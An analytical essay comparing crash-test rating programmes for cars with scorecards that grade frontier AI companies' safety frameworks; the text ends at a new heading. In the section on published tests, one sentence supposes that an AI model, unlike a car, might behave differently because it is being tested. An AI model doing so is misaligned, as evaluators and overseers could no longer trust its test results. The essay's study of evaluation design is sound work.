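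Viano estimated how many injuries the crashes of 1994 to 2015 would have caused if cars had still had the injury risks of 1988 to 1991. He found 9,144 more severe injuries in fast crashes but 8,959 fewer in slow ones, a net increase of only 185. For serious injuries of all kinds, a belted driver's risk in a frontal crash was 1.66 percent in models from 1961 to 1989 and 1.39 percent in models from 2010 to 2021, which he treated as no meaningful change.

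His point about speed is good. Euro NCAP's move to a 35 km/h crash in 2026 rests on similar reasoning, and Kahane's figures also show most of the gain coming early. But the 0.33 percent figure understates the test's relevance, because a belted occupant in one of these crashes is about 26 times as likely to be severely injured as the average belted occupant in a frontal crash (8.6 / 0.33).

The calculation that leaves a difference of 185 injuries is much weaker. Viano had no earlier risk figures for crashes below 20 mph, so he assumed that the old cars had been 60 percent less risky at those speeds, as they appeared to be between 20 and 30 mph. About 29 percent of the severe injuries happened in these slow crashes, and the assumption accounts for roughly half of the 8,959. If the risk below 20 mph had stayed the same, the newer cars would have avoided nearly 5,000 severe injuries.

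The figures of 1.66 and 1.39 percent don't show that nothing changed, either. Their standard errors are 0.37 and 0.33, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a rise of 0.7 percentage points to a fall of 1.2. That range includes a fall of 0.83, which would halve the risk. The older group also mixes cars from before and after the first NCAP tests, and the comparison, unlike Kahane's, doesn't match cars in the same crash.

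In Swedish data, by contrast, cars launched from 2015 to 2018 had a 58 percent lower risk of serious or fatal injury in two-car crashes than those launched from 1980 to 1984. Lie and Tingvall also looked for signs that highly rated cars did worse in milder crashes and found none, although their method didn't cover very mild ones. Neither result concerns the American full-width test.

The Safety Record replied to Viano in 2025, after he repeated the charge in an editorial that called for cutting NHTSA's budget by 60 percent. The reply doesn't examine his 2024 calculations. Much of it concerns his credibility, because he testifies for manufacturers in lawsuits and a Vermont judge once threw out most of his testimony in a case about a collapsed seat. More relevantly, it cites an IIHS study of seats in rear impacts, which found that better protection in severe crashes did not lead to more injuries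 in mild ones. The study shows that engineers can avoid the trade-off in seats, but not that they have avoided it in frontal crashes.

### The back seat

If ratings cause improvements, protection should improve most where programmes test it. The back seat offers a way to check this, because American frontal ratings long covered only the people in front. The back seat was originally safer. Then front seats got better belts and cars got better crumple zones, and after a few decades the risk of dying was 46 percent higher in the back than in the front, according to Michigan Public (2026). The front may simply have improved faster, without the back becoming more dangerous.

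NHTSA had evidence of the problem from the start. In its 1979 crash tests, it put a dummy of a six-year-old in the back seat, held only by a lap belt. The dummy's head readings averaged 2,711, about two and a half times the driver's, and every car with usable readings far exceeded the injury limits. Viano reviewed the old test files and found no sign that the agency had ever published these results.

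Euro NCAP began rating the protection of rear passengers in frontal crashes in 2015. By 2020, Edwards reports, almost all European vehicles had rear belts with load limiters and pretensioners, which pull the belt tight at the start of a crash. The American programmes didn't test rear passengers in frontal crashes until recently, and rear protection there fell behind. Many manufacturers sell in both markets and had the same technology available. This difference is better evidence that ratings change cars than a general decline in deaths would be, because better roads and medical care can't explain why manufacturers fitted new belts in the rear seats of European cars.

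### Counting the lives saved

IIHS has put a number on its own contribution. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that its crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They ask how many people would have died if the share of cars rated good in each test had stayed where it was at the start. For each year, they calculate

lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

where F is the number of deaths in the relevant kind of crash, E the reduction in the death rate in cars rated good, G the share of cars rated good that year and G₀ the share at the start. Suppose 1,000 people die in side crashes in a year, a good rating reduces the death rate by 47 percent, and the share of such cars has risen from 10 to 90 percent. The formula gives about 652 lives saved, because 1,652 people would have died with the original mix of cars.

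Schumacher and colleagues attribute the whole rise in good ratings to IIHS. They argue that NHTSA's full-width frontal test had been running for well over a decade before IIHS began testing, so its main effect should already have been visible. They also limit the comparison to cars with frontal airbags and, from the 2008 models on, to cars with side airbags and stability control, so that IIHS gets no credit for equipment the law was about to require. The sudden improvement among models redesigned from 1995 onwards supports their attribution. But at least some cars would surely have improved without IIHS, and including them makes the estimate too high.

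E is also uncertain because the calculation doesn't adjust for the driver's age and sex or the car's weight, although most of the results are close to those of earlier studies that did. More than half of the lives, about 26,900, are those of people who weren't wearing a belt. The 40 percent overlap test appears to help them far more than it helps belted people, with a reduction of 44 percent compared with 19 percent, even though the dummy in that test wears a belt. A stronger cabin and better airbags may help people whether or not they wear a belt, but differences between drivers could also produce this gap.

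In its 2024 estimate, NHTSA instead credits lives saved to particular technologies, such as seat belts and airbags, and mostly to the federal standards behind them. It credits NCAP only for the programme's first few years and gives IIHS no separate number, because the improvements are already counted. Adding the two estimates would therefore count some lives twice.

The best-known European figure can't be checked in this way. The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), from the British motoring organisation that helped found the programme, says that Euro NCAP "has helped save more than 78,000 lives in Europe since 1997." The AA doesn't say which deaths it counted or what it compared them with. The figure averages 3,900 lives a year over 20 years, but the early years can't have contributed much, since few cars on the road had been designed with the ratings in mind.

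Estimates of Euro NCAP's effect depend heavily on the comparison chosen, because European law became much stricter in the same period. Before the new rules, according to The AA, the only crash test that British law required was a 30 mph frontal impact without dummies, which a car passed or failed by how far the steering wheel moved. The new legal crash tests applied to new models from 1998 and to all new cars from October 2003. Comparing actual deaths with those expected in a fleet of 1997 cars would attribute to Euro NCAP all the effects of these laws and any progress manufacturers would have made anyway. Comparing them with those expected in a fleet that only just met the new laws would give a smaller number. The European Commission credits Euro NCAP with a significant influence on car design "together with key legislative provisions", but does not say how much each contributed.

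## Designing for the test, and the checks against it

By 2012, nearly every new American car did well in the frontal crash tests of both NHTSA and IIHS, but more than 10,000 people a year still died in frontal crashes. Adrian Lund, then president of IIHS, said that most manufacturers designed their cars to "ace" those two tests and had left another kind of crash unsolved. Volvo Cars' *New crash test aims to drive improvements in frontal collisions* (2012) reprints the announcement.

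In a small overlap crash, only the front corner of the car hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle. Such crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats, according to Insurance Journal (2012). The parts meant to crumple are mostly in the middle half of a car's front, so a corner impact misses them and pushes the front wheel back into the footwell.

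### Three of eleven

Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test*, describe 16 full-scale crashes with three midsize models that IIHS used to evaluate possible versions of the test. In the version it chose, a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, on the driver's side. IIHS began with 11 luxury and near-luxury cars:

| Rating | 2012 models |
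|---|---|
| Good | Acura TL, Volvo S60 |
| Acceptable | Infiniti G |
| Marginal | Acura TSX, BMW 3 series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC |
| Poor | Audi A4, Lexus ES, Lexus IS, Mercedes-Benz C-Class |

The S60 had the best structure. Volvo says it had run similar tests since the late 1980s, long before any rating depended on them. In later tests of cheaper cars, the Toyota Camry and Prius v were both rated poor. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are cheap cars safer than expensive ones?* points out that the Camry shares a platform with the Lexus ES.

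Within two years, 13 manufacturers had redesigned models to do better. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, found three methods. Engineers strengthened the passenger compartment, made the structure around the fender absorb energy, or added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways away from it. In eight models tested before and after the changes, the compartment was crushed inwards by 6 to 45 cm less.

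These changes had side effects. A car pushed sideways throws the dummy further towards the door, and a stiffer car stops more abruptly. In three cases the manufacturer hadn't adapted the belts and airbags well enough, and the risk of injury was higher than before the redesign.

### The untested side

IIHS engineers noticed that some of the new reinforcements were only on the left, where the driver sits in American cars. The institute's spokesman, Russ Rader, called this a "Band-Aid approach" in an interview with Mays for *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* (2015). A company whose next full redesign was years away could fix the driver's side sooner. IIHS had encouraged this because cars always have a driver but often have no front passenger. The manufacturers weren't cheating, but buyers couldn't know that the good rating covered only the driver's seat.

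To find out how much it mattered, IIHS took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
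| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 25 cm more intrusion; the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 33 cm more intrusion; the door opened |

Intrusion is how far a crash pushes parts of the car into the passenger compartment. The RAV4's rating rose from poor in 2013 to good in 2015, but Toyota hadn't made the same improvements on the passenger's side, according to News Sniffer's *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*.

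When engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. IIHS thinks Subaru and Mazda probably used a stronger material or slightly thicker metal on one side, which can't be seen from outside. The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V may be normal variation between tests, or the mountings for the pedals and steering wheel may brace the driver's side. So the trial suggests one-sided strengthening in four of the seven models.

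IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side with 40 percent overlap, and both would have earned a good rating. Other programmes run that test in countries where the driver sits on the right, so a car sold worldwide has to pass it on both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. The RAV4's passenger side was therefore good in the 40 percent overlap crash but poor in the small overlap crash, which no programme used to rate that side. This is only one model, but the difference is hard to explain except by which tests were run.

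Mays had asked the manufacturers about this the year before. Honda said it protected both sides equally, which the CR-V's result roughly confirmed. Fiat Chrysler said it designed for real-world safety, not for outside tests. Toyota called the information proprietary.

IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in October 2017 and required at least an "acceptable" rating for its higher 2018 award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that one of the other three cars was rated acceptable and two were rated marginal. None had a seriously weak structure. In the two marginal cars, the Chevrolet Malibu and the Volkswagen Passat, the passenger dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard. The Mazda 6 earned a good rating despite 23 cm of intrusion on the passenger's side and 13 cm on the driver's, because the dummies' readings were low.

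FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs were good on the passenger's side by April 2018, compared with one of seven in the trial. IIHS has combined the two sides into a single rating since 2024, and most cars now do well on both.

### Choosing the test car

A manufacturer that could pick its own test car might send one with better welds or a special airbag, so IIHS buys its cars from dealers. Euro NCAP does the same when a model is already on sale. Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* says it buys the cars anonymously and needs up to four for one assessment. The manufacturer learns the identification numbers only when the cars are at the laboratory.

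For a model that is supposed to have a rating on the day it goes on sale, Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) requires cars chosen at random from normal production, with a type approval and the latest software. If inspectors find a part labelled "prototype" or "sample", even one that has nothing to do with safety, Euro NCAP repeats the test and holds back the rating. It must also take test cars for the manufacturer's next two models from places such as dealers' stock or the factory, at least a month after the first customers get their cars.

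Which version of a car is tested matters as much as which individual car. Euro NCAP tests the best-selling version but counts only safety equipment that is standard across the whole model range. Equipment that customers can delete from the order or must pay for by subscription doesn't count as standard. IIHS usually crashes a "typically equipped" car of the most popular body style, which it identifies from insurance policies. For headlights and automatic braking, it often uses better-equipped versions, according to its *Test Vehicle Selection* (2021). A good braking result may therefore be a poor guide to how well the cheapest version brakes. IIHS has closed this gap for headlights by requiring acceptable or good ones on every version for its 2025 awards (IIHS, 2025).

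Euro NCAP lets manufacturers earn a second rating for a car with an optional safety pack. CarAdvice's *Euro NCAP stars fall for facelifted models* reports that the Kia Stonic got three stars as standard and five with a pack that added automatic braking and lane assistance. Under the 2026 rules, at least half of the cars sold must have the pack, and advertisements must show the lower rating too. A manufacturer that misses the sales requirement can't apply for a second rating again.

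### How far a rating reaches

Euro NCAP crash-tests one version of a model and then decides which other versions can have the same star rating. Its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) sets the weight limits. If the tested car weighs 1,600 kg, versions between 1,440 and 1,760 kg need no further data. For versions up to 1,920 kg, the manufacturer can supply its own results for the offset, side barrier and pole crashes. Heavier versions need official tests, and so does an electric version of a petrol car, whatever its weight.

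The manufacturer's own results for another version of a tested car may come from crashes or simulations. That version shares the rating if its scores are within 10 percent of the tested car's and it would earn at least as many stars. The rule lets a version that scores slightly lower get the same stars, but testing every combination of body and engine would cost too much. Euro NCAP's website lists the versions that a rating doesn't cover.

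A Euro NCAP rating now lasts through the three-year period in which the car was tested and the two periods after that. A car tested in January 2026 keeps its stars until the end of 2034, almost nine years, while one tested in December 2028 keeps them for just over six. In Australia, ANCAP introduced a six-year limit in 2018. ANCAP's *Current Vehicle Models and Expected Rating Expiries* (2024) lists the Audi Q3, which went on sale there in October 2019, with a 2018 rating that ended in December 2024, little more than five years after the car's launch.

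During that time the car can change, especially its software. Every 12 months, Euro NCAP asks the manufacturer to confirm that the hardware and software are the same or that any changes would still meet the 10 percent rule. If the manufacturer doesn't answer, Euro NCAP can suspend the rating. The check relies on what the manufacturer reports, but Euro NCAP also publishes the software version of the car it tested, so owners can see whether their own car's version is different. IIHS also asks about design changes every year and compares the answers with public sources.

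Repeat tests need strict rules because a manufacturer would like to replace a bad result with a better one. Euro NCAP may ask for a retest only if the original test didn't follow the protocol. The new result replaces the old one, which stays unpublished. If the manufacturer instead improves the car and has it assessed again, Euro NCAP publishes both ratings.

### Predictions that count as results

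In 2013 Euro NCAP began letting manufacturers predict the test results for a pedestrian's head hitting the front of a car, and then checked a sample of the predictions. Since 2026 manufacturers may also predict the dummy readings in the full-scale crashes. Two tests of identical cars give somewhat different readings, and Ellway and colleagues say the 2026 change is meant to avoid arguments over this random variation. They say it is also meant to make the crashes easier to combine with sled tests and simulations.

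Euro NCAP compares each prediction with its own measurement. If the two differ by no more than 25 percent of the width of a colour band in either direction, Euro NCAP uses the predicted value in the rating. Otherwise, it uses the measured value.

Take the small-woman dummy in the passenger seat in the 50 km/h offset crash. Her chest earns full points at 18 mm of compression and none at 34. Suppose that points fall in a straight line between these limits and that each colour band is 4 mm wide, so that the tolerance is 1 mm. The manufacturer predicts 24 mm:

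| Measured | Difference | Value used | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 mm | 1.5 mm better | 22.5 mm | 72% |
| 23.2 mm | 0.8 mm better | 24 mm | 62.5% |
| 24.8 mm | 0.8 mm worse | 24 mm | 62.5% |
| 25.5 mm | 1.5 mm worse | 25.5 mm | 53% |

A wrong prediction carries no penalty here, because the car gets the score it would have had without a prediction. A manufacturer can therefore be a little optimistic. In this example it could gain at most 1 mm, or about 6 percent of the points for the chest. That is less than a tenth of a point out of 100, though the same optimism about every body region might gain it a point in total. Optimism is riskier in the braking tests, where a confirmed miss lowers the score.

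IIHS goes further and will base a whole rating on a crash test the manufacturer ran itself. Its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) doesn't require an IIHS engineer to witness the crash. The company sends video, photographs, intrusion measurements and the dummy's sensor data, and IIHS works out the grade. How much IIHS accepts depends on its experience with the company. For the driver-side small overlap test, it accepts data only for redesigns of models it has rated before. For the passenger-side test, a new model also qualifies if it earned a good driver-side rating in IIHS's own crash test. IIHS always tests headlights and runs the updated 40 percent overlap crash itself. When it introduced the passenger-side rating, it promised occasional audit tests.

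NHTSA relies on manufacturers' data for its new pedestrian ratings and verifies only some of the cars. If it checked one model in ten at random, a company that exaggerated the results of a single model would have a 90 percent chance of going undetected. If the company exaggerated the results of ten models, that chance would fall to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Such audits therefore deter repeated exaggeration better than they deter a single false claim. Euro NCAP's braking tests are less vulnerable because the laboratory spot-checks every rated model.

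### Checking a simulation

A simulated crash leaves no wrecked car to inspect, so Euro NCAP checks the model in stages. The virtual dummy must first pass a qualification procedure. Simulation results are then compared with the two sled tests, and this comparison determines whether the other three frontal simulations count. For human body models, the manufacturer must also repeat some of the qualifying runs with the same software version and settings it uses for the car.

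Comparing a model with the sled tests can't prove that it accurately predicts a crash nobody has physically tested. One of the three simulations has a small woman driving in a 56 km/h crash. The nearest physical tests have her driving at 35 km/h or sitting in the passenger seat at 56 km/h. A model that matches both is probably fairly accurate for crashes in between, but the manufacturer runs both the simulations and the sled tests.

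Outsiders can't repeat the check because Euro NCAP keeps manufacturers' data strictly confidential, and IIHS destroys the detailed data once it has set a rating, keeping only summary figures. Companies might not share their recordings without these limits, but a researcher who suspects an error years later won't be able to examine the detailed data.

### Who pays for the crash

A Euro NCAP member, a third party or the manufacturer can nominate a car, and whoever nominates it pays for its tests. A company that pays also normally picks the laboratory, and laboratories want repeat business. To limit this conflict of interest, Euro NCAP has the final say on the laboratory and allows no more than three tests in a row of the same make at any one of them. Whoever pays has no influence on which version of the car is tested.

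A manufacturer could also sponsor a car and then delay its rating, because Euro NCAP doesn't publish a rating for a sponsored car until the company has supplied its data. But if the model is still unrated six months after the first cars are registered, a member can take over. The 2026 publication rules require Euro NCAP to give the specification of the test car and the versions covered. They don't mention naming the sponsor, which would be easy to add.

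IIHS normally pays for the cars it tests. A manufacturer that wants a test outside the regular schedule reimburses IIHS for the price of the car, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. Jalopnik's *How Your Car Gets Crash Tested* explains that this often happens when the award criteria change and IIHS can't afford to test every candidate. Losing these reimbursements would hardly threaten IIHS, since insurers provide its entire budget, according to its press releases.

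Insurers and buyers both want fewer injuries, but their interests differ more over damage that is cheap to repair. IIHS rates systems that prevent reversing crashes, which seldom hurt anyone seriously but lead to some of the most common insurance claims. It runs those tests only as time permits, because its main purpose is to save lives (IIHS, 2025). So insurers' funding has some influence on what IIHS tests, but there is little sign that it distorts the grades, and insurers gain nothing when a dangerous car gets a flattering grade.

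Governments are in a more awkward position when they rate cars that their own voters build, because a lenient test protects jobs and avoids the risk of embarrassing a national manufacturer. The clearest evidence of this pressure concerns timing and publicity rather than scores. NHTSA stopped distributing *The Car Book* under a new president, and in 2025 it postponed its new tests by a year at the industry's request, though partly because its own documents were late. It does publish its proposals and its answers to the companies' comments, so anyone can see what the companies asked for.

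### A fair test is a known test

Manufacturers and buyers both need a published, repeatable test. If the barrier, speed and dummy changed from car to car, a good result might mean only that the car had an easier crash, and a manufacturer could reasonably dispute a bad one. But engineers also learn from a published test exactly where the barrier will be. The body of a car can't behave differently because it is being tested, as an AI model might, but its designers can put the steel where the barrier will hit. If American manufacturers now mainly tune belts and airbags to earn stars, as has been claimed, they are also designing for the test.

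A published test can include a random element. For its roof-strength rating, IIHS chose at random whether to press on the driver's or the passenger's side, so manufacturers had to strengthen both. Rader said in 2015 that IIHS was considering the same for the small overlap test. A random choice needs only one crash per model, but two cars with the same weak passenger side could get opposite grades by luck. IIHS chose instead to rate both sides, which is fairer but takes twice as many crashes. That is one reason it accepts manufacturers' data for the second crash.

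A programme also has to decide when to drop a test. IIHS dropped the roof test in 2022, when virtually every car was earning a good rating and a federal standard required similar strength. The small overlap test is harder to drop. No other organisation ran such a test when IIHS published the passenger-side trial, so manufacturers would have had much less reason to keep the reinforcements if IIHS had stopped.

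## Scorecards that grade AI companies

The organizations that grade frontier AI developers mostly work from documents: the companies' safety policies, the reports they publish with new models, and their answers to questionnaires. Much of the grading concerns safety frameworks, in which a company explains how it will find and limit catastrophic risks from its models.

An early scorecard design came from GovAI, a British research organisation. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed grading safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, such as robustness. They published the rubric without grading any company. Other organisations have since graded companies regularly, using their own criteria.

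### Nine companies and seven experts

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all AI. It has published four editions since November 2024, and this one covers nine companies and 37 indicators:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
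| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling systems that match or exceed humans |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reports, stance on regulation |

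The institute's staff collected public evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, most of them computer science professors, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The experts grade against an absolute standard, but each decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

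The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades. Existential safety, which has four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, which has ten.

| Company | Score | Grade | December 2025 | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
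| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | F |

The letters appear to be rounded down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, although the institute gives it a C+ in one passage of its text. If all seven experts graded a domain, one of them grading OpenAI a full letter higher in that domain would have been about enough to earn it a C+ overall. The institute had also changed part of the assessment since December, adding the indicators on incidents and military use, and one new expert had joined the panel. OpenAI's lower grade is therefore weak evidence that its practices got worse.

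The domain grades are more informative. No company ran trials with people to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm, and almost none allowed independent outside review of its safety evaluations. In existential safety, the experts found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy. The three did better than the rest mainly because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers.

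The institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that just discloses little. It can't check most claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also keeps the individual experts' grades confidential. Nobody outside the institute can recalculate its grades from the evidence, whereas anyone with the dummy readings can recalculate NHTSA's stars.

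### How a written plan gets a percentage

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, uses fixed weights and publishes its reasons for every score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the longest account of this method, grades the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish one. The grades are based only on the frameworks themselves.

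The scorecard has 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them ("risk treatment"), and governance. Each criterion is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A commitment worded "we will" earns more than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

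Amazon's score for containment, the security measures that keep thieves from copying a model, shows how the percentages add up. Amazon got 90 percent for describing its measures precisely, because it filled nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. It got 50 percent for showing that the measures are sufficient, since it uses mathematical methods to verify some of them. The description counts for 60 percent and the proof for 40:

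containment = 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74

This is the best containment score of the 12. A strong commitment to outside verification could have replaced it if that had scored higher, but Amazon made none. The next step combines containment with safeguards against misuse (25 percent) and with evidence that a model will not escape human control (10 percent):

mitigation = 0.35 × 74 + 0.35 × 25 + 0.30 × 10 ≈ 38

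Mitigation makes up half of risk treatment. The other half is continuous monitoring, where Amazon scored 8 percent, so its risk treatment score is 23. With 11 for identifying risks, 16 for analysing them and 21 for governance, the overall score is

(11 + 16 + 23 + 21) / 4 ≈ 18

Amazon's excellent containment score contributes only about three of those 18 points.

Amazon's result is also the median. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8 percent. Risk analysis was the weakest dimension. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI's threshold for misuse is over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But no company states what probability of such harm it would accept, whereas NHTSA's stars and Euro NCAP's limits both depend on probabilities of harm.

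Stelling and colleagues also estimated the score of a company that copied the best existing text on every criterion. It would get 54 percent, three times the median. (Their abstract gives 51, apparently because it uses OpenAI's 28 percent for risk analysis instead of the combined 39.) This suggests that most companies could promise much more than they do, since competitors have already made the stronger promises. But taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion also favors the scorers' most generous judgements, so 54 is probably a little high.

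Some of the best passages come from smaller developers, which may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to keep them. One is G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 percent. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses in a footnote. This conflict of interest hardly affects the main finding, because the combined score would still be about 52 percent without G42.

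SaferAI's public ratings and this study are two forms of the same project. The first ratings appeared in October 2024 and drew on everything the companies had published, including research papers. SaferAI then limited the evidence to frameworks because companies vary widely in how much else they publish. Semafor reported that Meta overtook Google DeepMind in the 2025 round, after scoring half as high in the previous one. Meta had published a framework in the meantime, but the narrower evidence probably also helped Meta by excluding Google DeepMind's large output of research.

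SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores in the study are older. Anthropic's 34 percent, for example, is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Hidden prompts

MLCommons, an engineering consortium whose members include AI companies, grades AI products rather than company documents. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. MLCommons sends a chatbot about 12,000 secret prompts, and a set of AI models judges whether each answer is acceptable. Developers can practise on a similar number of published prompts. Keeping the test prompts secret makes it harder for developers to train a model on them, much as testing a randomly chosen side of a car's roof kept manufacturers from strengthening only that side.

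The five grades run from "poor" to "excellent", and most depend on how a system compares with a reference system. A "very good" system gives fewer than half as many unacceptable answers as the reference, while an "excellent" one gives fewer than one unacceptable answer in a thousand. A relative scale becomes outdated as models improve, just as NHTSA's baseline of 2008 cars did. The first version also tested only single questions and answers, so its grades are a poor guide to AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

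The AI Safety Index uses test results too. Four of its nine indicators for current harms are based on safety benchmarks or collections of them. But its experts regarded good benchmark results as "basic functionality" and marked companies down for harm in actual use. xAI failed the current harms domain after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors.

### Do the scorecards agree?

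Five companies appear in both the 2026 index and SaferAI's study:

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks only | SaferAI study, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The two scorecards rank the five companies the same way in nine of ten pairwise comparisons, differing only on Google DeepMind and Meta. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, as the index does, with scores of 20 percent and 5 percent.

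Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard counts. Meta's framework describes step by step how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe, and it earned 41 percent for this kind of risk modelling, while Google DeepMind's earned 13 percent. Google DeepMind's framework also contains more hedged wording. The index and AI Lab Watch give credit for research and for the reports published with new models, and Google DeepMind does much better than Meta on both.

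A difference of one percentage point is also too small to mean much. The criterion on publishing risk models counts for 4 percent of SaferAI's total score, and Google DeepMind scored 25 on it. If the researchers had rated its text one step higher, at 50, the company would have gained a point and overtaken Meta.

The two scorecards diverge more on governance. SaferAI gives xAI 16 percent and Google DeepMind only 12, while the index gives xAI an F and Google DeepMind a C−. SaferAI looks for named people and committees in the framework, and Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The index's governance domain covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Because the two bodies assess different things, both may be right, as with the side-impact ratings of IIHS and NHTSA.

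The scorecards' overall agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they share material. For the safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence SaferAI had gathered, though its own experts did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's records of the companies' safety research. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could carry over into the institute's index.

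### Have grades changed what companies do?

Companies respond most directly by filling in the questionnaire. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced for the institute that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. Five of nine also answered in 2026, though xAI no longer did. Answering takes little effort and helps the grade directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Still, the survey brings out information. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind disclosed some details of theirs in their answers or in related documents.

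Companies have also put more of their plans in writing. Siméon Campos, who heads SaferAI, told Semafor that at first they had no written plans. But the grades may not explain this change, because the 12 companies in SaferAI's study had promised governments a framework before either organisation graded anyone. European and Californian law now call for such documents too, and the institute connects the latest updates with approaching legal deadlines. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, made the same promise in 2024 and got a D in December 2025, but it still had no framework by June 2026.

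Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is the best candidate for an improvement caused by the grades. Its newer framework has more detail on identifying risks, which the scorecards reward. But the index's experts noticed a change of attitude at Meta after its leadership changed, which could explain the improvement equally well.

Despite these signs of progress, the leading companies have retreated from the most important promise in their frameworks. The index's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios put this finding in the headline of its article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what competitors did. It dropped that promise, and one expert thought this had undermined safety frameworks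 throughout the industry, yet the company kept its C+ and its first place. If dropping such a promise doesn't lower a company's grade or rank, the overall grade gives it little reason to keep one.

A bad crash rating can reduce a carmaker's sales. A similar effect on AI companies is mostly conjecture so far. Stelling and colleagues expect reputation to matter for hiring and for relations with regulators, but none of the four works they cite in support is about AI companies. Two are about how a company's social reputation helps it recruit, and one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth, evidently cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian schoolchildren.

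Business customers would find the index hard to use when choosing a model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in production. Each company gets a single grade that covers everything from its legal structure to its lobbying, not just the product a customer would buy. Investors have more reason to care about the company as a whole, and SaferAI hopes they will use its scores to judge their exposure to AI risks.

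SaferAI helped draft G42's policy, the only clear case of a rater influencing a company's policy. A company that wants a better framework can evidently get one with outside help, but this doesn't show that a bad grade would have had the same effect.

### Documents and conduct

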